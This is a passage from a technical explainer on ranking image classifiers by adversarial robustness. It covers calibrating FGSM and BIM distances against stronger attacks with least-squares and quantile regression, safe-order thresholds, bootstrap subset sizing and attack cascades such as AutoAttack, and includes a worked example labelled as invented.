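where $a(x)$ is the distance the cheap attack finds and $\hat d(x)$ the corrected one. The evaluator fits $\beta_1$ and $\beta_0$ by least squares on the subset. Marro and Lombardi suggest this correction because the relation between attack distances and exact distances was so close to linear on their networks.

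Each model needs its own calibration line, because a shared line with a positive slope changes the mean distances but not their order. For the same reason, calibration cannot correct a ranking of images within a single model.

Least squares aims at the average, so the corrected distance is too high for some images and too low for others. Quantile regression lets the evaluator choose how often each error happens. It fits the same kind of line but minimises a lopsided cost:

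$$\text{cost} = \begin{cases} q\,(d-\hat d) & \text{if } d \ge \hat d, \\ (1-q)\,(\hat d-d) & \text{if } d < \hat d, \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the exact or strong distance. With $q$ = 0.01, putting the line above an image's true distance costs 99 times as much per unit as putting it below. The line therefore drops until only about 1% of the true distances lie beneath it, which makes it a cautious estimate. With $q$ = 0.5, half the distances lie on each side.

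Marro and Lombardi tested these lines by five-fold cross-validation. For each network, they split the images into five parts, fitted the line on four and counted how many exact distances in the fifth lay below it, then repeated this for the other parts. They did this for 18 networks with two sets of attack settings, which makes 36 averages per quantile:

| Intended share below the line | Average share found |
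|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 to 1.3%, with one exception at 4.1% |
| 50% | 49.8 to 50.4% |
| 99% | 89.8 to 99.0% |

The 99% line did worst on the largest MNIST network after adversarial training, where the share was about 90% under both settings. On the other five adversarially trained networks, the share was at least 98%.

This is probably because attacks often find the exact minimum. Many images then have a true distance equal to the attack's distance, and the 99% line passes so close to them that a tiny shift moves many of them across it. Consistent with this explanation, the networks with the smallest overestimates tended to have the worst 99% lines. The error may also matter little in practice, since the attack's distance is already an upper bound for every image. The 1% line is more useful because an attack provides no lower bound.

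Marro and Lombardi fitted these lines to the smallest distance found by seven attacks. BIM by itself follows the exact distances less closely, so its 1% line would probably have to be lower. They had roughly 2,000 images per network. In a subset of 200, only two images determine where the 1% line goes, so a 10% line is more realistic.

### Calibrating on one model and using it on another

The cross-validation tested new images on the same network, so it is not evidence that a line fitted on one network works for another. Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not hold for other data or other defended models.

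Cinà and colleagues found that BIM's ℓ∞ optimality was between 95% and 98% on four of their five CIFAR-10 models, but 83.5% on the fifth, which has misleading gradients. FGSM's optimality ranged from 52% to 84% and was highest on a model trained for certified robustness. Optimality is not the same as the overestimate factor, but differences this large make it unlikely that either attack overestimated minimal distortion by the same factor on every model.

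An evaluator who has measured the factor on $k$ models can say something about the next one, if it is effectively another random draw from the same population. The chance that its factor is larger or smaller than all $k$ earlier ones is then

$$\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

That is one in three after five models and one in ten after nineteen. Networks that differ only in their random seed may meet the condition, but a model trained with a new method does not, and earlier measurements won't cover it, however many there are. The procedure therefore runs the strong attack on a subset for every model.

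### An invented example with five models

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator runs BIM on all the test images for five models and a strong attack on a subset:

| Model | BIM distance | Factor | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.060 | 1.20 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.045 | 1.50 | 0.030 |
| C | 0.043 | 1.10 | 0.039 |
| D | 0.030 | 1.25 | 0.024 |
| E | 0.012 | 1.20 | 0.010 |

B is slightly ahead of C under BIM, but BIM overestimates B's distance far more than C's, and correcting for this puts C ahead. The other nine pairs keep their order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

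The safe-order condition would have flagged the problem. The factors range from 1.1 to 1.5, so a ratio of BIM distances above 1.5/1.1 = 1.36 guarantees the order:

| Neighbours under BIM | Ratio | Order guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.33 | no |
| B and C | 1.05 | no |
| C and D | 1.43 | yes |
| D and E | 2.50 | yes |

BIM ranked A and B correctly, but the condition cannot confirm their order, because their true distances would have been 0.040 and 0.041 if A's factor had been 1.5 and B's 1.1. The gap between C and D also settles every pair with one model above the gap and one below, since those ratios are even larger. The remaining pair to check is A and C, and its ratio of 1.40 is just large enough to settle the order, so only two of the ten pairs remain in doubt.

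The corrected order should be checked for sampling error, because the correction factors come from a subset of the images. In the corrected order A, C, B, D, E, the ratios between neighbours are 1.28, 1.30, 1.25 and 2.40. If sampling error can move each corrected distance by 5% either way, neighbours with a ratio above 1.05/0.95 = 1.11 cannot swap places, so the whole order holds. If the error can be 15%, the threshold rises to 1.35 and only the order of D and E is settled. The evaluator would then have to run the strong attack on more images for A, B, C and D.

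### Choosing the subset size

A pilot run on perhaps 100 images shows how large the subset has to be. The evaluator runs both attacks on these images for every model, then recalculates the factors and corrected distances on a thousand bootstrap samples of the images. This gives an interval for each factor and shows how often the ranking order of each pair of models reverses.

The intervals shrink with the square root of the subset size, so halving them takes four times as many images. In the invented example, suppose the pilot leaves an error of 12% either way on B and D. The threshold is then 1.12/0.88 = 1.27, slightly more than their ratio of 1.25. With 400 images the error would fall to about 6% and the threshold to 1.13, which is low enough to rank B and D.

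Unlike a formula that assumes a standard shape for the distances, the bootstrap can calculate the intervals without that assumption. Bosman, Berger and colleagues found that for most adversarially trained networks the distances do not follow a log-normal distribution, a natural candidate for quantities that are always positive. But the bootstrap can only reuse the images in the subset. If BIM fails badly on 1% of images, a random subset of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those images.

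Testing more images is not always worth the computation. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, two CIFAR-10 defences classified 67.9% and 67.8% of 1,000 images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255, a difference of one image. The standard error of each figure is about 1.5 percentage points. A stronger attack would be unlikely to separate such models reliably, so the evaluator should report a tie.

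An evaluator does not have to run the strong attack at full length on every model. Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles so that a run of 4,000 passes can be extended to 8,000 or 12,000 without starting over. In ℓ∞, 4,000 passes were enough to reject a model trained against three norms at once.

### The cascade

To rank models by robust accuracy at a fixed ε, the evaluator can use a cascade of attacks. A fast attack runs first on all the images that the model classifies correctly. Any image that the model misclassifies after a perturbation within ε needs no further testing, because one such perturbation proves that the model is not robust on that image. The stronger attack runs only on the remaining images. On small networks, an exact solver can then check the images that withstand both attacks.

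The cascade doesn't lose accuracy, because a perfect method would also count every image fooled by the first attack as an error. Tjeng and colleagues confirmed that their exact solver found a fooling change for every test image that PGD had fooled. If the first attack is weak, the second just has more images to test. This is the main difference from ranking by the first attack alone, where each image it misses makes the model look more robust.

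If the first attack takes $c_1$ passes per image, the second takes $c_2$, and a share $s$ of the images survives the first, the average is

$$c_1 + s\,c_2.$$

AutoAttack is itself a cascade. In the ℓ∞ results of Scionis and colleagues, its pass counts work out to roughly 9,600 extra passes for each image that survived to the end. A cascade therefore saves the most passes on fragile models and the fewest on robust ones.

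Running FGSM before AutoAttack would add little. AutoAttack's first attack is 100 steps of Auto-PGD, or about 200 passes, and it would fool nearly all the images that FGSM fools. Most of the time is spent on the remaining images, which get nine targeted runs each of Auto-PGD and FAB and then 5,000 queries of Square. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead tries to reduce the computation through the choice of attacks. It presents an automatic way to build an ensemble from AutoAttack's components, aiming for a high success rate in few steps.

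A cascade at one ε does not measure distances, but a BIM search can serve as its first stage for many values of ε. If BIM fools the model on an image at a distance of 0.02, an attack is already known to succeed on that image for every ε of 0.02 or more, so the strong attack only has to test smaller values.

Marro and Lombardi use the same logic to protect a classifier in operation. Their method, Counter-Attack, attacks each incoming image and flags it if the attack changes the classifier's decision within ε. Combining a heuristic attack with a method that proves lower bounds sorts the images into proven fragile, proven robust and undecided.

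### When FGSM is enough, when to use BIM, and when to use neither

An evaluator can reasonably use FGSM alone to shortlist from many variants of one ordinary model if they measure distance in ℓ∞, have checked the factors on some of the variants, and find gaps between the variants that exceed the safe-order threshold. They can also reject a new model if its mean FGSM distance is already below an established model's mean under a strong attack, but they cannot use FGSM to show that the new model is better.

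BIM is the better choice for comparing models that differ in architecture or training, and for ranking the images of one model. It still needs a separate factor for each model, and an ordinary model's factor should never be used for an adversarially trained one.

Neither attack is enough to judge a new defence. Calibration may not help, because masked gradients can make both BIM and the strong attack fail. Both would then find distances that are similar but much too large, so the calibration factor would be close to 1, which looks like excellent agreement. The evaluator should therefore use a gradient-free attack such as Square alongside the strong attack, and adapt the attacks to the defence. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, and for 13 of them robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than published.

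Only an exact solver or a certifier can guarantee robustness. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification required a lot of computation even on some of their CIFAR and traffic-sign networks.
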